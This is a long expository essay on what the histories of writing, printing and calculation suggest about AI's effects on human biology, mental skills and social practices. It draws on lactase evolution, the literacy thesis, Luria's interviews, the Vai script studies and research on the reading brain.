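# AI and Earlier Tools of Thought: What Writing, Printing and Calculation Suggest About Changes in Human Nature and Social Practice

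## The argument from earlier tools, and three senses of "human nature"

Tools of thought are the devices and techniques that people use to remember, calculate, reason and communicate. Most lists of them start with writing and go on to printing, the abacus, the pocket calculator, satellite navigation and web search. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, many writers have added artificial intelligence (AI). They usually mean large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems trained on vast amounts of text to produce language, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

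LLMs are new, so people use the longer histories of writing, printing and calculation to predict what AI will do to human beings. How accurate those predictions are depends on what each earlier tool changed. "Writing changed us" might be a claim about genes, about what a typical person can do in their head, or about schools, courts and letters, and evidence for one of these claims is often no evidence for the others.

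### The argument in full

People seldom spell the reasoning out. In full it goes like this:

1. Earlier tools, such as writing, printing and calculators, changed how people think and live.
2. AI resembles those tools in the relevant respect.
3. So AI will change people in similar ways.

Some writers use the argument to reassure and others to announce upheaval. *Closer to Language than Steam* (Fang, Tao and Li, 2025) does both. It recalls Plato's worry that writing would ruin memory, and answers that literacy greatly amplified the human intellect. It also quotes with approval a Brookings Institution report that ranks AI as the biggest thing since Gutenberg's press.

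This is an argument by analogy, and the second premise has no content until someone specifies how AI and the older tool are alike. Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton (2026), in *AI is (not) the new*, complain that comparisons of AI with the printing press, electricity or steam power are usually vague on this point. Someone who calls AI the new printing press might be thinking of how widely it spreads information, which authorities it unsettles, or how fast the culture changes around it. Each reading suggests a different lesson from history and a different policy.

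A comparison can also fail once we specify how the two tools are supposed to be alike. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, a paper on job tests that let candidates use an AI assistant, point out that a calculator computes but does not decide what to compute. An AI assistant given the whole task can often finish it alone. Calculators have a fairly good record in schools. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a paper on AI and human judgment, cites meta-analyses of 79 and 54 classroom studies in which calculator use improved students' skills. But if calculators did little harm because students still had to work out which sum to do, that record is weak evidence about a tool that does this for them. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* leaves open whether generative AI will break with the older pattern.

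The conclusion is also vague, because "change people" can mean many things. Writers often describe the change as one in "human nature", but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Human Nature* describes serious disputes among philosophers about the concept's content, including whether the expression refers to anything. In discussions of tools, the phrase covers inherited biology, the mental skills that people in a given time and place typically develop, and the practices and institutions they live by. These change by different means and at very different speeds.

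### Inherited biology

The philosopher David Hull argued from evolution in *On Human Nature* (1986) that human beings have no fixed essence. Natural selection needs differences to act on, so variation in genes, bodies and behaviour is essential to any species that evolves by it, including *Homo sapiens*. A set of unvarying traits is therefore very unlikely to distinguish human beings. If all living humans did happen to share such a set at some moment, that would be largely an evolutionary accident. Hull concluded that anyone who bases ethics, or anything else, on human nature is basing it on "historical happenstance".

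In *A Plea for Human Nature* (2008), the philosopher Edouard Machery accepts Hull's case against essences but keeps the term "human nature". An essence would be a set of properties that are each necessary, and together sufficient, for being human. Under Machery's "nomological notion", human nature is instead the set of traits that humans tend to have because of how their species evolved. It is like a field guide's description of a bird species, which remains useful even though some individual birds do not fit it.

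For Machery, a trait belongs to human nature if most humans have it and they have it as a result of evolution. Walking on two legs qualifies, even though some people cannot walk. The belief that the son of a god died on a cross in Jerusalem does not, because only about one human in six holds it. Nearly everyone believes that water is wet, but that belief does not qualify either, because people learn it. One can object that this belief also depends on evolution, since nobody could form it without an evolved sense of touch. Machery replies that a trait belongs to human nature only if it has an evolutionary history, meaning that it is a modification of some older trait. Human shame is probably a modification of an emotion in the last common ancestors of humans and the great apes. The belief that water is wet has existed for a long time, but it is not a modification of an older trait.

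Machery accepts that this thin notion of human nature neither defines what a human is nor sets a standard for what a normal one should be like, so a critic might say it is human nature in name only. But calling a trait part of human nature in this sense still makes a claim that could be false, namely that the trait is common and that social learning alone does not explain it. Machery also allows that human nature in this sense can change, though a tool could change it only by altering what humans inherit.

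Something close to that has happened at least once. In gene-culture coevolution, people take up a practice that changes which genes help their carriers survive and have children, and the population's genes shift over many generations. The standard example is dairying. The body breaks down lactose, the sugar in milk, with an enzyme called lactase, which mammals normally make much less of after weaning. As Krüttli, Bouwman and colleagues (2014) explain in *Ancient DNA Analysis Reveals High Frequency of European Lactase Persistence Allele (T-13910)*, at least five human populations have independently evolved mutations that keep the body making lactase into adulthood. The trait is dominant, so one copy of the mutation is enough. In Europe a single changed letter of DNA accounts for most cases. Nearly 35 per cent of people alive today have the trait, according to *Unlocking Ethiopia's genomic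 landscape and its global significance*, a review of genetic research.

People used milk long before the lactase persistence mutation was common. *Dairying, diseases and the evolution of lactase persistence in Europe* (2022) compares about 7,000 traces of animal fat from ancient pottery, collected at more than 550 sites, with DNA from more than 1,700 prehistoric people. The earliest milk residues come from north-western Anatolia in the seventh millennium BC, and the first farmers brought dairying with them into Europe. Most of those farmers, and perhaps all, lacked the mutation. The earliest known carrier lived around 4700 to 4600 BC, and the variant reached appreciable frequencies only by about 2000 BC. The study estimated the variant's selective advantage at 1.1 to 1.7 per cent per generation of 28 years. *The selection landscape and genetic legacy of ancient Eurasians*, a separate analysis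 of ancient DNA, gives a slightly higher estimate of 1.9 per cent and dates the start of the rise to about 6,000 years ago, though specialists have long argued over the timing.

Such change is slow because a gene variant spreads only as far as its carriers leave more surviving children than other people do, and the difference is usually small. Let p be the variant's share of all copies of the gene in a population. In the simplest model of selection, an advantage s multiplies the odds p/(1 − p) by 1 + s in each generation. At s = 0.015, the odds take about 47 generations, or 1,300 years, to double. A variant that starts at 1 per cent needs about 309 generations, or 8,600 years, to reach 50 per cent. Gutenberg's press is about twenty generations old, the pocket calculator two, and ChatGPT a seventh of one. Twenty generations of equally strong selection would move a variant from 1 per cent to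 roughly 1.3 per cent.

Dairying was also an unusually strong case. In *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA*, Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson (2026) tested for selection in 7,244 individuals from five regions and confirmed that strong selection that carries a variant through a whole population is rare in recent human evolution. They infer that even at the lactase gene, selection in Europe was strong only until about 100 generations ago and then declined.

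Drinking milk did not drive the change by itself either. When *Dairying, diseases and the evolution of lactase persistence in Europe* compared models of the variant's spread, the amount of milk people used in a given place and period explained the spread no better than constant selection did. About 92 per cent of the people without the variant in the UK Biobank, a large British health database, mainly use ordinary fresh cow's milk, and they show little sign of harm. The study proposes that milk was dangerous to such people chiefly during famine or amid infection, when diarrhoea can kill. The DNA data were 689 times more probable under a model in which selection varied with swings in population, a stand-in for famine, than under one with constant selection. They were 284 times more probable under a model in which selection varied with how densely people were settled. A practice can also change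 much faster than genes do. Very few people in China have the variant, yet milk consumption there has grown more than 25-fold in five decades.

### Mental skills

Reading shows how a tool can alter minds without genetic change. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes notes in *Précis of Cognitive Gadgets* (2019) that written language is only 5,000 to 6,000 years old, too young for genetic evolution to have produced brain mechanisms specialised for reading. Yet readers do have such mechanisms, which they acquire as children through demonstration, instruction, feedback and encouragement from other people. Heyes calls the result a "cognitive gadget", a specialised mental mechanism that general learning abilities build from information in the surrounding culture. In her image, culture changes the mills of the mind as well as the grist, meaning the mechanisms of thought as well as its contents.

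Reading relies on a part of the brain that is older than writing. *Primed for Reading*, a review of a book on the reading brain, describes how this region evolved to recognise objects. In people who grow up among texts and teachers, it comes to recognise letters, then pairs of letters, then words. Reading needs this region, but the region alone does not explain why anyone reads.

Heyes extends the idea to language, imitation and mindreading, the ability to work out what other people think and feel. This is a far bolder claim than the one about literacy. *The Cultural Evolution of Human Nature* observes that it calls into question most of what students of cultural evolution had assumed to be innate. Heyes would decide such cases by asking whether a child's surroundings contain enough information for learning to explain the skill, since genetic inheritance must supply whatever is missing. If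 Heyes is right about mindreading, it would probably not be part of human nature in Machery's sense, however universal it is, because people would acquire it mainly through social learning.

However that dispute ends, reading shows that people can invent a tool, teach its use, and so give most of a population a new mental mechanism within one childhood. The mechanism can disappear just as quickly, because children inherit their literate parents' genes but don't learn to read if nobody teaches them.

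### Practices, and what a tool makes inevitable

A practice is a shared activity with its own standards, roles and ways of training newcomers. Mathematics is a practice in which mathematicians agree on what counts as a proof, referees check papers, and students learn by working problems. Letter-writing is another. A practice can change while everyone's abilities stay the same. If the staff of an office give up letters for the telephone, they can still write a good letter the next morning, but they no longer have occasion to. Over some years, the office also loses the way its juniors used to learn letter-writing.

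People often talk as if a tool's properties fix its social effects whatever people do with it, a view called technological determinism. Qadri and colleagues draw a distinction that helps show how far this is true in a given case. A consequence is structural if it follows from how the tool works, so that nobody can operate the tool without making it possible. It is contingent if it depends on choices and institutions that could have been different. One structural consequence of the printing press was that it could produce thousands of identical copies, which eliminated the errors scribes made when copying by hand. The division of the Catholic Church was contingent because it depended on movements to translate religious texts into everyday languages and on local princes who gave political protection.

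A determinist therefore has to show that the effects people care about are structural. This is difficult because the same mechanism can have different effects in different settings. The telegraph shortened the gap between an event and the news report of it, and in commodity markets the same speed gave rise to modern financial speculation. Qadri and colleagues also concede that the line between structural and contingent effects is open to dispute. Dairying shows why the distinction is still useful. Anyone who drinks fresh milk takes in lactose, but whether that killed people, and so whether gene frequencies changed, depended on hunger and disease.

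### Performance with the tool and without it

Psychologists use the term cognitive offloading for handing a mental task, such as remembering or calculating, to something outside the head. Writing a shopping list is a simple example. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* sums up the research as a trade-off in which people who offload do better on the immediate task but have less unaided memory and skill for whatever they offloaded. People also often decide when to offload based on mistaken beliefs about their own minds.

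So the question of whether a tool makes people better at something has two answers, which may differ. Salomon, Perkins and Globerson (1991), in *Partners in Cognition*, distinguished effects *with* a technology, which occur while a person works in partnership with it, from effects *of* a technology, which remain when the person works without it. Salomon (1998), in *Novel Constructivist Learning Environments and Novel Technologies*, illustrated the difference with a metronome. A piano student plays more rhythmically while the metronome ticks, which is an effect *with* it. If months of such practice give the student a better general sense of rhythm, even without the metronome, that is an effect *of* it. But the student may only have learned to follow the ticks, and may drift when they stop.

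Aided performance is how well someone does a task with a tool, and unaided performance is how well they do it after the tool is gone. Deskilling is the loss of an unaided skill, or the failure to acquire it, because a tool does the work. An experienced pianist who comes to rely on a metronome loses some of the ability to keep time without it. A beginner who always plays with one never acquires that ability, so an observer who looks only for decline will miss the harm.

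Telling these outcomes apart takes at least three measurements, made before people have the tool, while they use it, and after it is removed. It also takes a comparison group that practises without the tool, since most people improve with practice. Researchers often skip the measurement after removal. Yan, Greiff and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI*, criticise a meta-analysis of 69 studies that set out to examine "student learning" and reported a large gain in academic performance, 0.7 standard deviations. They think the figure probably reflects success on the immediate task. They also discuss a study in which undergraduates gave better feedback on one another's work with AI assistance, but the improvement shrank once the assistance stopped. Peh and colleagues mark the work that a candidate delivers with the AI, then switch it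 off to measure what the candidate understands.

Salomon, Perkins and Globerson argued that both effects depend on the user's "mindful engagement" in the partnership and are not fixed properties of the machine. They thought the same of older technologies such as writing. This is hard to reconcile with determinism, since it implies that two people can use the same tool for the same number of hours and develop different skills.

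They also asked whether intelligence belongs to the individual or to the person and machine together. (Some philosophers argue that external aids can be literal parts of a person's thinking, a view called the extended mind.) They set out two answers. One emphasizes what the person and machine can do together, and the other emphasizes the "cognitive residue" that the person carries away, which matters more to educators. Which counts for more depends on whether the person will ever have to work without the tool, and that varies with the practice. Concert audiences expect a pianist to keep time without a metronome, while few employers still expect an accountant to add long columns by hand.

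## Writing and reading

### The charge in the *Phaedrus*

In Plato's dialogue *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells a story about the invention of writing. The god Theuth offers writing to the Egyptian king Thamus as a recipe for memory and wisdom. Thamus answers that it will have the opposite effect, because people who rely on written marks will stop exercising their memories. They will also read about many things without being taught them, and so will seem wise while knowing very little. People now often quote the story to suggest that fears about new tools always prove false.

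Socrates also complains that a text cannot answer questions. Written words "go on telling you just the same thing for ever", whereas a speaker can clear up a misunderstanding and adapt the explanation to the listener. Plato made this complaint in writing, and Goody and Watt (1963), in *The Consequences of Literacy*, interpret him as torn about writing rather than simply against it.

Thamus could have meant that people would bother to memorise less, or that they would become worse at memorising. The feats of trained reciters are little evidence that people without books had better memories. In India, reciters have handed down the Vedic chants, some of which run to tens of thousands of verses, for as long as 3,000 years, but they rely on specialised techniques. Huettig and Mishra (2014), in *How Literacy Acquisition Affects the Illiterate Mind*, a review of research on people who cannot read,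 describe one in which the reciter says two neighbouring words in the right order, then in reverse, then in the right order again, before moving on to the next word. The chants are also little evidence about life before writing. One date that Goody and Watt cite for the arrival of writing in India is the eighth century BC, which would mean that Indian society has had writing for most of the chants' history.

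Recall in other oral traditions is usually much freer. The encyclopedia entry *Literacy* (Turin and Hanks, 2021) summarises the anthropologist Ruth Finnegan's finding that performers of oral literature improvise and innovate, often in dialogue with their audience. Anthropologists who wrote performances down helped create the mistaken impression that such traditions pass on a fixed text.

Tests on living people give Thamus little support either. When psychologists working in Liberia showed people 24 common objects and later asked what they had seen, literacy made no overall difference. Nor did it affect how well adults remembered folk stories. In some later tests, people who had spent years memorising the Qur'an did slightly better than people who could read only a local script. Adults who cannot read do worse than those who can at repeating strings of digits. Huettig and Mishra report a 2003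 study in which illiterate adults managed 4.1 digits on average, adults with four years of schooling 5.2, and adults with nine years 7.0. But people who never went to school have had little reason to practise repeating digits. In a 2009 study that tested memory for positions in space instead, illiterate adults did not differ significantly from adults with little schooling.

There is no good evidence that writing made people worse at memorising. Thamus's warning is more plausible as a claim about what people choose to memorise, since a society that keeps its lists in writing has less need of people who know them by heart. That would be a change in practices, not in mental skills.

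### The literacy thesis

The anthropologist Jack Goody and the literary historian Ian Watt were more interested in what people without writing forget than in how much they remember. Their 1963 essay became the standard statement of the literacy thesis, the claim that writing itself produced new kinds of reasoning and society.

Goody and Watt begin their argument with societies without writing, where knowledge passes through a long chain of face-to-face conversations and, apart from material objects, exists only in people's heads. People remember what matters to their present lives and drop or reinterpret the rest. Since no older version survives for comparison, nobody notices the change. Goody and Watt call this process homeostatic, by analogy with the way a body keeps its internal condition steady.

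The best evidence in "The Consequences of Literacy" comes from West Africa. The Tiv of Nigeria recite genealogies that go back some twelve generations to a founding ancestor, and cite them in court disputes over what one man owes another. Early British administrators wrote these genealogies down for later officials to consult. Forty years later, the Tiv told officials that the written versions were wrong. The officials took the lists as fact and could not accept that people without writing knew the past better than their own predecessors had. But since the lists were written, people had been born and died, and groups had moved and split. The Tiv used the genealogies as a guide to current relationships, so they had adjusted them without noticing.

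Goody's field notes from Gonja, a state in northern Ghana, contain a clearer example. Around 1900, people there said that the founder, Ndewura Jakpa, had seven sons, one for each division whose chief could become ruler of the state. Two of the divisions disappeared at about that time, one through a merger and the other through a change of boundaries. When researchers recorded the story again sixty years later, people said that Jakpa had five sons.

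Writing interrupts this editing. The Homeric poems were probably written down between 750 and 650 BC, and from then on the Greeks could compare an old account of their gods and heroes with their own beliefs. Within a century or two, many writers found the old stories inconsistent or offensive. Hecataeus wrote at about the end of the sixth century that "the stories the Greeks tell are many and in my opinion ridiculous". Xenophanes rejected gods who behaved disgracefully and looked too much like human beings.

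Goody and Watt accept that people in oral societies have doubts, but think these doubts fail to accumulate, because a sceptical remark makes no lasting impression and people adjust the story a little and carry on. Greek sceptics wrote their objections down, so later writers could start from them. By the end of the fifth century, the historian Thucydides had rejected an earlier writer's chronology of early Athens and relied largely on his own notes and eyewitnesses.

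The last step is from scepticism to logic. A reader can consider a written word such as "justice" apart from any speaker or occasion, which makes it natural to ask for a definition. Plato and Aristotle went on to look for rules of argument that apply to any subject. In support, Goody and Watt point out that an argument as long as Plato's *Republic* would be very hard to compose or follow by ear alone. They also note that the Greeks used one word for both "element" and "letter of the alphabet", and that Aristotle used letters to stand for the terms of a syllogism, an argument that draws a conclusion from premises.

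Egypt, Mesopotamia and China had writing long before classical Greece, so the thesis needs an explanation of why the change came in Greece. Goody and Watt attribute much of it to the number of people who could read. Even the simplified cuneiform of Assyria required a reader to learn at least six hundred signs. Only a small class of scribes mastered such systems, and they had an interest in keeping it that way. The Greek alphabet, with a few signs for individual consonants and vowels, was far easier to learn, and Plato allowed three years for it.

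Others made stronger claims. The classicist Eric Havelock, whose *Preface to Plato* also appeared in 1963, treated the alphabet as the foundation of a new and more powerful way of thinking. Walter Ong, a scholar of literature, held that writing is "absolutely necessary" for science, history and philosophy, and that people cannot reach their full mental potential without it. Huettig and Mishra find no experimental evidence that the alphabet gives its users any intellectual advantage over users of other scripts.

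The Gonja case is a persuasive part of the 1963 argument because researchers wrote the story down twice, and the number of sons in it changed with the number of divisions. The step to logic is weaker, since it rests mainly on alphabetic writing spreading and logic developing in Greece at around the same time. Other societies can't provide an independent test, because those that later adopted an alphabet on a large scale, such as Rome, also adopted other parts of the culture they took it from. Goody and Watt concede this, call their generalisations tentative, and doubt that anyone will ever establish whether the alphabet was a cause of the Greek innovations or only a necessary condition for them.

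Their own examples also show that writing can strengthen a tradition as easily as unsettle it. The Hebrews had writing for some six centuries before they published a generally recognised text of the Torah that anybody could study. Until then, most people learned the tradition by listening, and the written book was a holy object in the temple. Writing by its nature leaves a lasting record, but whether anyone uses that record to criticise the tradition depends on who can read it and what they are allowed to do with it.

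The thesis also moves too easily from history to psychology. Scribner and Cole (1978), in *Unpackaging literacy*, object that people may have needed writing to develop a form of reasoning but not need it to learn that reasoning today. A child might now learn it by talking with a teacher or watching discussions on television. So even if the story about Greece is right, it does not show that learning to read changes how a particular person reasons. Researchers have to compare people to find out whether it does.

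### Luria in Central Asia

In 1931 and 1932, the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria interviewed people in Uzbekistan and Kirghizia, where the state was opening schools and literacy courses and turning peasants into collective farmers. He wanted to know whether social change on this scale also changed how people think. Some of the people were illiterate villagers who had taken no part in these changes, some worked on collective farms and could read a little, and some were schoolteachers.

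In one task Luria showed people pictures of a glass, a saucepan, a bottle and a pair of spectacles, expecting them to set the spectacles apart because the other three are vessels. One villager wanted to remove the bottle instead, saying that it held vodka, which is bad for people. Even after the experimenter explained the vessel grouping, the villager kept the spectacles in, saying that a cook with poor eyesight needs them. Villagers also called a drawn circle a plate or a coin, and a square a window frame.

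Luria also posed syllogisms. He told people that cotton grows well where it is hot and dry and that England is cold and damp, then asked whether cotton could grow there. People usually refused to judge places they had not seen. One person replied that, going by the questioner's words, cotton should not grow there, but added that one would need to know what the spring was like. That person had drawn the inference but declined to assert it. Similarly, a villager given a sum that misstated the distance to a nearby town protested that the town was farther away and claimed to be unable to solve such a problem, then divided twenty by four and gave the right answer.

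People with only a year or two of schooling easily sorted objects by category. Luria concluded that the illiterate villagers reasoned well about matters that directly concerned them but lacked experience with theoretical problems.

These interviews cannot isolate the effect of reading. The people who could read had also attended classes, and many had joined collective farms, where they did new kinds of work and met new people. Any of these experiences might have taught them to go along with an experimenter's odd questions. Luria's reports also call for caution. He claimed that illiterate Uzbeks did not see common optical illusions, but Huettig and Mishra cite later historians who found that Kurt Koffka, the psychologist in charge of those tests, disagreed. In 1934 Luria himself wrote that nearly everyone tested saw the illusions just as Europeans do.

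Later studies also failed to separate the effects of literacy from those of schooling. In Senegal in the 1960s, the psychologist Patricia Greenfield found that Wolof children who went to school changed their basis for sorting objects more readily than unschooled children did, and could say why things were alike. Greenfield took this as a sign of abstract thinking, which she argued writing encourages because written language has to make sense outside its immediate setting. But children learn many things in school besides reading. To isolate the effect of literacy, psychologists needed a place where people learned to read and write without going to school.

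### The Vai of Liberia

Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole studied the Vai of the north-west coast of Liberia, who had invented their own script about 150 years earlier. Each character stands for a syllable, and people learn the script from one another, without schools or professional teachers. Between 20 and 25 per cent of Vai men could read and write it. Some Vai also went to Western-style schools, and some learned to read Arabic in order to study the Qur'an. Learning the Vai script did not give people a large body of book knowledge, and apart from their script and religion, the Vai lived much as their neighbours did.

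Scribner and Cole (1978), in *Literacy without Schooling*, began with a survey of more than 700 adults. It included tasks on which schooling was already known to help Liberians, and sorting and verbal reasoning problems like those other psychologists had used as evidence that literacy affects thinking. People with more schooling performed better, as in earlier studies. Unschooled people who could read the Vai script did no better on any of the tasks than people who could not read at all.

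A later report from the same project helps explain the poor results on syllogisms. Many illiterate people failed a problem that began with the premise that all houses in Liberia are made of iron, because they knew this was false and rejected it. They did much better when the problem concerned blue stones on the moon, about which they had no opinion. Most of the difficulty lay in accepting the rules of the exercise, which schools teach.

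The psychologists then tested a narrower hypothesis, that learning to read teaches people to analyse language. They asked people to distinguish a name from the thing it names, define words, reason from a syllogism, and say what was wrong with an ungrammatical sentence. Vai readers did slightly better on some tests, for instance at explaining a grammatical error in spoken Vai. But people who did well on one test were no more likely to do well on another. If literacy had given people a single general ability to think about language, their scores on the tests should have been correlated.

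After a year with little to show, Scribner and Cole stopped basing their tests on psychological theories and began designing them around what they saw people do with the script. Literate Vai wrote and received between one and forty letters a month. A letter writer can't see when the reader is confused, so the letter has to contain everything the reader needs. Scribner and Cole guessed that practice at this would make people better at explaining things in general.

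To test the idea, they taught people a simple board game in which two players race counters over eight coloured stripes, moving according to the colour of a chip drawn from a cup. The players learned it with very little verbal explanation. Each person then had to explain the game, without the board, to somebody who had never seen it, and to dictate a letter explaining it to someone far away. Dictation allowed people who could not write to do the letter task too.

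Men who could read and write the Vai script explained the game far better than those who could not. They gave more information about it and described its materials more often, both face to face and in the letter. They almost always began by saying what kind of game it was, such as a race between two people that one of them wins. Vai letters open in a similar way. A farmer had told the researchers that a good letter must first make the reader understand that the writer is informing him of something.

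Scribner and Cole based another test on watching men struggle to read. Vai writers leave no spaces between words and do not mark tone, which can change a word's meaning, so readers say strings of syllables aloud in different ways until they make sense. Scribner and Cole played recordings of sentences broken up into either words or syllables, and asked listeners to repeat each sentence and answer a question about it. Vai readers had no advantage when the breaks fell between words. When the sentences came syllable by syllable, experienced readers did better than everyone else, including people who had read for fewer years.

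People took both tests without the script in front of them, so these are gains in unaided skill that came from using a tool. The pattern of gains also matches how people used the script. This makes it somewhat less likely that the differences arose because quicker or more talkative people had chosen to learn it, though the psychologists did not measure anyone's skills beforehand. On every task, some people who could not read scored highly.

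The study does not refute everything in the literacy thesis. Goody replied in 1987 that literacy affects whole societies over time, and that comparing individuals misses this. The Vai used their script mainly for letters, records and accounts, and had no large written literature to argue over. Huettig and Mishra also doubt that anyone can fully separate literacy from schooling, since people who teach a script outside school probably do some of what schoolteachers do. But if learning the Vai script brought some of the benefits of school, Vai readers should have done better on the survey, and they did not.

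Scribner and Cole expected the effects of literacy to broaden as people used it for more purposes. They preferred to describe literacy as a practice, like weaving or playing the piano, with skills that depend on what people do with it. For example, learning to criticise a text may give a student habits of analysis that learning it by rote probably would not.

### Critics of the thesis, and Goody's reply

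From the 1980s, many anthropologists took a similar line. Brian Street attacked what critics call the "autonomous" model of literacy, which holds that writing has its own effects on minds and societies wherever people adopt it. Street and others in the movement known as New Literacy Studies replaced this single literacy with many local ones, each tied to particular institutions and relations of power. Turin and Hanks give examples that fit the autonomous model badly. People in Ecuador have used magical writing to criticise the state, and a Pueblo community in New Mexico strictly controls who may write and circulate documents to keep its knowledge secret.

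Finnegan's research on oral literature raises a different difficulty for Goody and Watt, who thought that criticism has trouble getting established when people only talk. An audience can interrupt a performer, ask what something means or dispute it, and no reader can do that to a book. In this respect Finnegan's evidence supports Socrates. Turin and Hanks also describe a Dayak community in Borneo with two kinds of heroic tale, which audiences do not consider equally true. Performers sing one slowly, to a drum, which leaves time for discussion, and chant the other quickly, so that listeners have to concentrate. Archaeologists have also found evidence that supports oral histories of the Tsimshian of British Columbia covering thousands of years.

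This evidence weakens the idea that people without writing live in a continuous present in which myth and history merge, but it does not overturn the Tiv and Gonja cases, in which people did revise the past. The 1963 essay also did not go quite as far as its critics suggest. Goody and Watt accepted that non-literate peoples distinguish folk tales from myths and legends, though less insistently, and that ritual recitation or professional remembrancers can protect parts of a tradition from revision. The remaining disagreement is over how much revision occurs and in which kinds of story. Finnegan's finding that performers vary their stories is compatible with a good deal of revision.

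Goody always maintained that writing does not act alone. Cole and Cole (2006), in *Rethinking the Goody Myth*, argue that both supporters and critics of his thesis had misread him. Michael Cole had studied the Vai and worked with Goody on a Vai case. They point out that, according to the 1963 essay, the effects of a script depend on the social limits people place on its use. The essay also attributes the spread of reading in Greece partly to a revival of trade, contact with the East and the lack of strong central government. In 1977 Goody wrote that he wanted a balance between denying all differences in thinking and exaggerating them into two separate kinds of mind.

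The critic John Halverson did not accept this defence. He thought that Goody's emphasis on the special powers of writing, combined with his concessions to social context, left the thesis with no definite claim. Cole and Cole see no contradiction, but they admit that nobody has yet worked out in detail how tool and setting interact. Without that detail, any society where writing failed to produce scepticism can be explained as having the wrong setting, and no evidence could count against the thesis. Goody and Watt's version partly avoids this problem because it names some of the conditions: an easy script, many readers, and no elite in control of the texts. Goody and Watt were probably not technological determinists, though some of their followers were.

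### Hearing the sounds in words

Research on adults who never learned to read has since found one large effect that does come from reading. It concerns phonemes, the smallest sounds that distinguish words, such as the "p" in "pin". In 1979 José Morais and colleagues asked thirty illiterate Portuguese adults, and thirty who had learned to read in adult classes, to add or remove a sound at the start of a word. Removing the first sound from "purso", for example, leaves "urso". When the answer was not a real word, so that nobody could find it among the words they knew, the illiterate adults were right 19 per cent of the time and the late readers 72 per cent.

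The effect comes from alphabets. Huettig and Mishra describe a study in which Chinese readers who knew no alphabet did about as badly on such tasks as people who could not read. They also describe elderly speakers of Serbo-Croat who had never attended formal school. Some had taken a reading course of a month at most during the Second World War, and more than forty years later they still did well, while those who had not taken it did badly. The course taught them that words are made of separable sounds, and it is hard to see how a month of teaching could also have improved their thinking in general.

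Havelock was right that the alphabet gives its users something other scripts do not, but the gain, an ability to pick out phonemes, is much smaller than a new mode of thought. People without this ability speak and understand their language perfectly well. Other differences between readers and non-readers shrink when the task is familiar. In one study, literate adults could name more animals than illiterate adults, but the two groups did equally well at naming supermarket foods.

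### The reading brain

In literate adults, the part of the brain that learns to recognise written words lies towards the back of the left hemisphere, whatever the script. Researchers call it the visual word form area. Since it cannot have evolved for reading, the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene proposed that learning to read takes over brain tissue that evolved to do something else, a theory called neuronal recycling. On this theory, the area appears in about the same place across readers because that patch of cortex suits reading. It is good at processing fine detail at the centre of our gaze, responds to the points where lines meet, and is connected to language areas.

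The original theory implied that if reading takes over brain tissue with an older function, that function should weaken or move elsewhere. The obvious candidate was face recognition, which depends on neighbouring tissue.

In 2010 Dehaene and colleagues published brain scans of 63 adults from Brazil and Portugal. Ten could not read, 22 had learned to read as adults, and 31 had been to school and could read. The word area responded more strongly to text in faster readers. *Let's face it* (Ventura, 2014), a review by one of the study's co-authors, reports that the scans also showed the expected competition. More literate people responded slightly less to faces in the left hemisphere and more in the right. Learning to read seemed to shift some face processing to the right hemisphere.

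This study compared groups, and the illiterate group was small. People in such groups also differ in age and background. Because brains differ, averaging over several people can make two neighbouring regions appear to overlap when they do not overlap in anyone. Following the same people as they learn avoids this problem.

*The emergence of the visual word form* (Dehaene-Lambertz, Monzalvo and Dehaene, 2018) reports brain scans of ten French six-year-olds as they learned to read. The researchers scanned each child six times, about two months apart, from the summer before school to the end of the first school year, and scanned eight of them again a year later. During the scans the children looked at words, numbers, tools, houses, faces and bodies, and pressed a button when the cartoon character Waldo appeared, which kept them attentive. At the start none could read more than seven words a minute.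 By the end of the first year the average was 33.

In the first two scans, no part of the brain responded specially to words. The word area appeared two to four months after school began, in the same place as in adults. The earlier scans showed that, before the child could read, the same spots had responded mildly to tools but not specially to faces. They kept their response to tools after they began to respond to words. The responses to faces, houses, bodies and tools did not shrink or move.

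Dehaene-Lambertz and her co-authors therefore revised the theory to say that reading takes over tissue that has not yet specialised and leaves specialised tissue alone. The response to faces in the right hemisphere still grew as a child's reading improved, much as it had in the adults in the 2010 study. Reading may also compete with faces and objects in a milder way. Over the two years, the tissue around the word area became more selective about which pictures it responded to, while the word area did not. Print might therefore occupy tissue that would otherwise have come to respond to faces or objects later in childhood. Dehaene-Lambertz and her colleagues could not test this with only ten children, all of whom were learning to read.

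Other work on young children does suggest some competition between reading and face processing. Ventura writes that four-year-olds who knew more letters and numbers had weaker left-hemisphere responses to faces. Chinese preschoolers who began reading early had more mature responses to written words than others their age and, temporarily, less mature responses to faces.

Behavioural tests suggest that the change in where the brain handles faces does not make readers worse at recognising them. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Literacy acquisition facilitates inversion effects for faces*, showed pairs of pictures, one after the other, to fifteen literate and fifteen illiterate adults from the same village in central China, and asked whether the two were identical. With faces, the literate adults were right 81 per cent of the time and the illiterate adults 73 per cent. The literate adults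 did better only when the pictures were the right way up, which suggests that they were better at taking in how the parts of an upright face fit together. A further experiment, with many of the same people, gave a similar result.

Reading may not have caused the improvement. The literate villagers had an average of nearly nine years of education and the illiterate villagers almost none, so Yang and colleagues, like Luria, have difficulty separating the effects of reading from those of schooling. In the French study, the children's memory for faces improved with time at school but not with reading speed. The evidence so far gives no reason to think that learning to read makes people worse at recognizing faces.

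### Which level changed

Literacy spread far too fast for genetic change to have played a part. In France, the share of people who could not read fell from about 60 per cent in 1740 to under 10 per cent in 1880, about five generations later. In India, the literacy rate rose from 12 per cent at independence in 1947 to 74 per cent in 2011. People who learn to read as adults also develop a brain area that responds to written words, though it responds less strongly than in people who learned as children, and their response to print is spread more widely across both hemispheres.

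Reading changed mental skills, but the changes that researchers can attribute to reading itself are fairly specific, such as recognising words at a glance and hearing the separate sounds in speech. Letter-writing made the Vai better at explaining things to people who were not present. The literacy thesis also credits writing with broader habits, such as sorting by abstract category or accepting a premise for the sake of argument. In the one large study that could separate the effects of literacy and schooling, these habits were associated with schooling. Schools as we know them depend on books, so writing may still be an indirect cause of the habits. A society that had writing but no schools would probably not acquire them just by teaching everyone to read and write.

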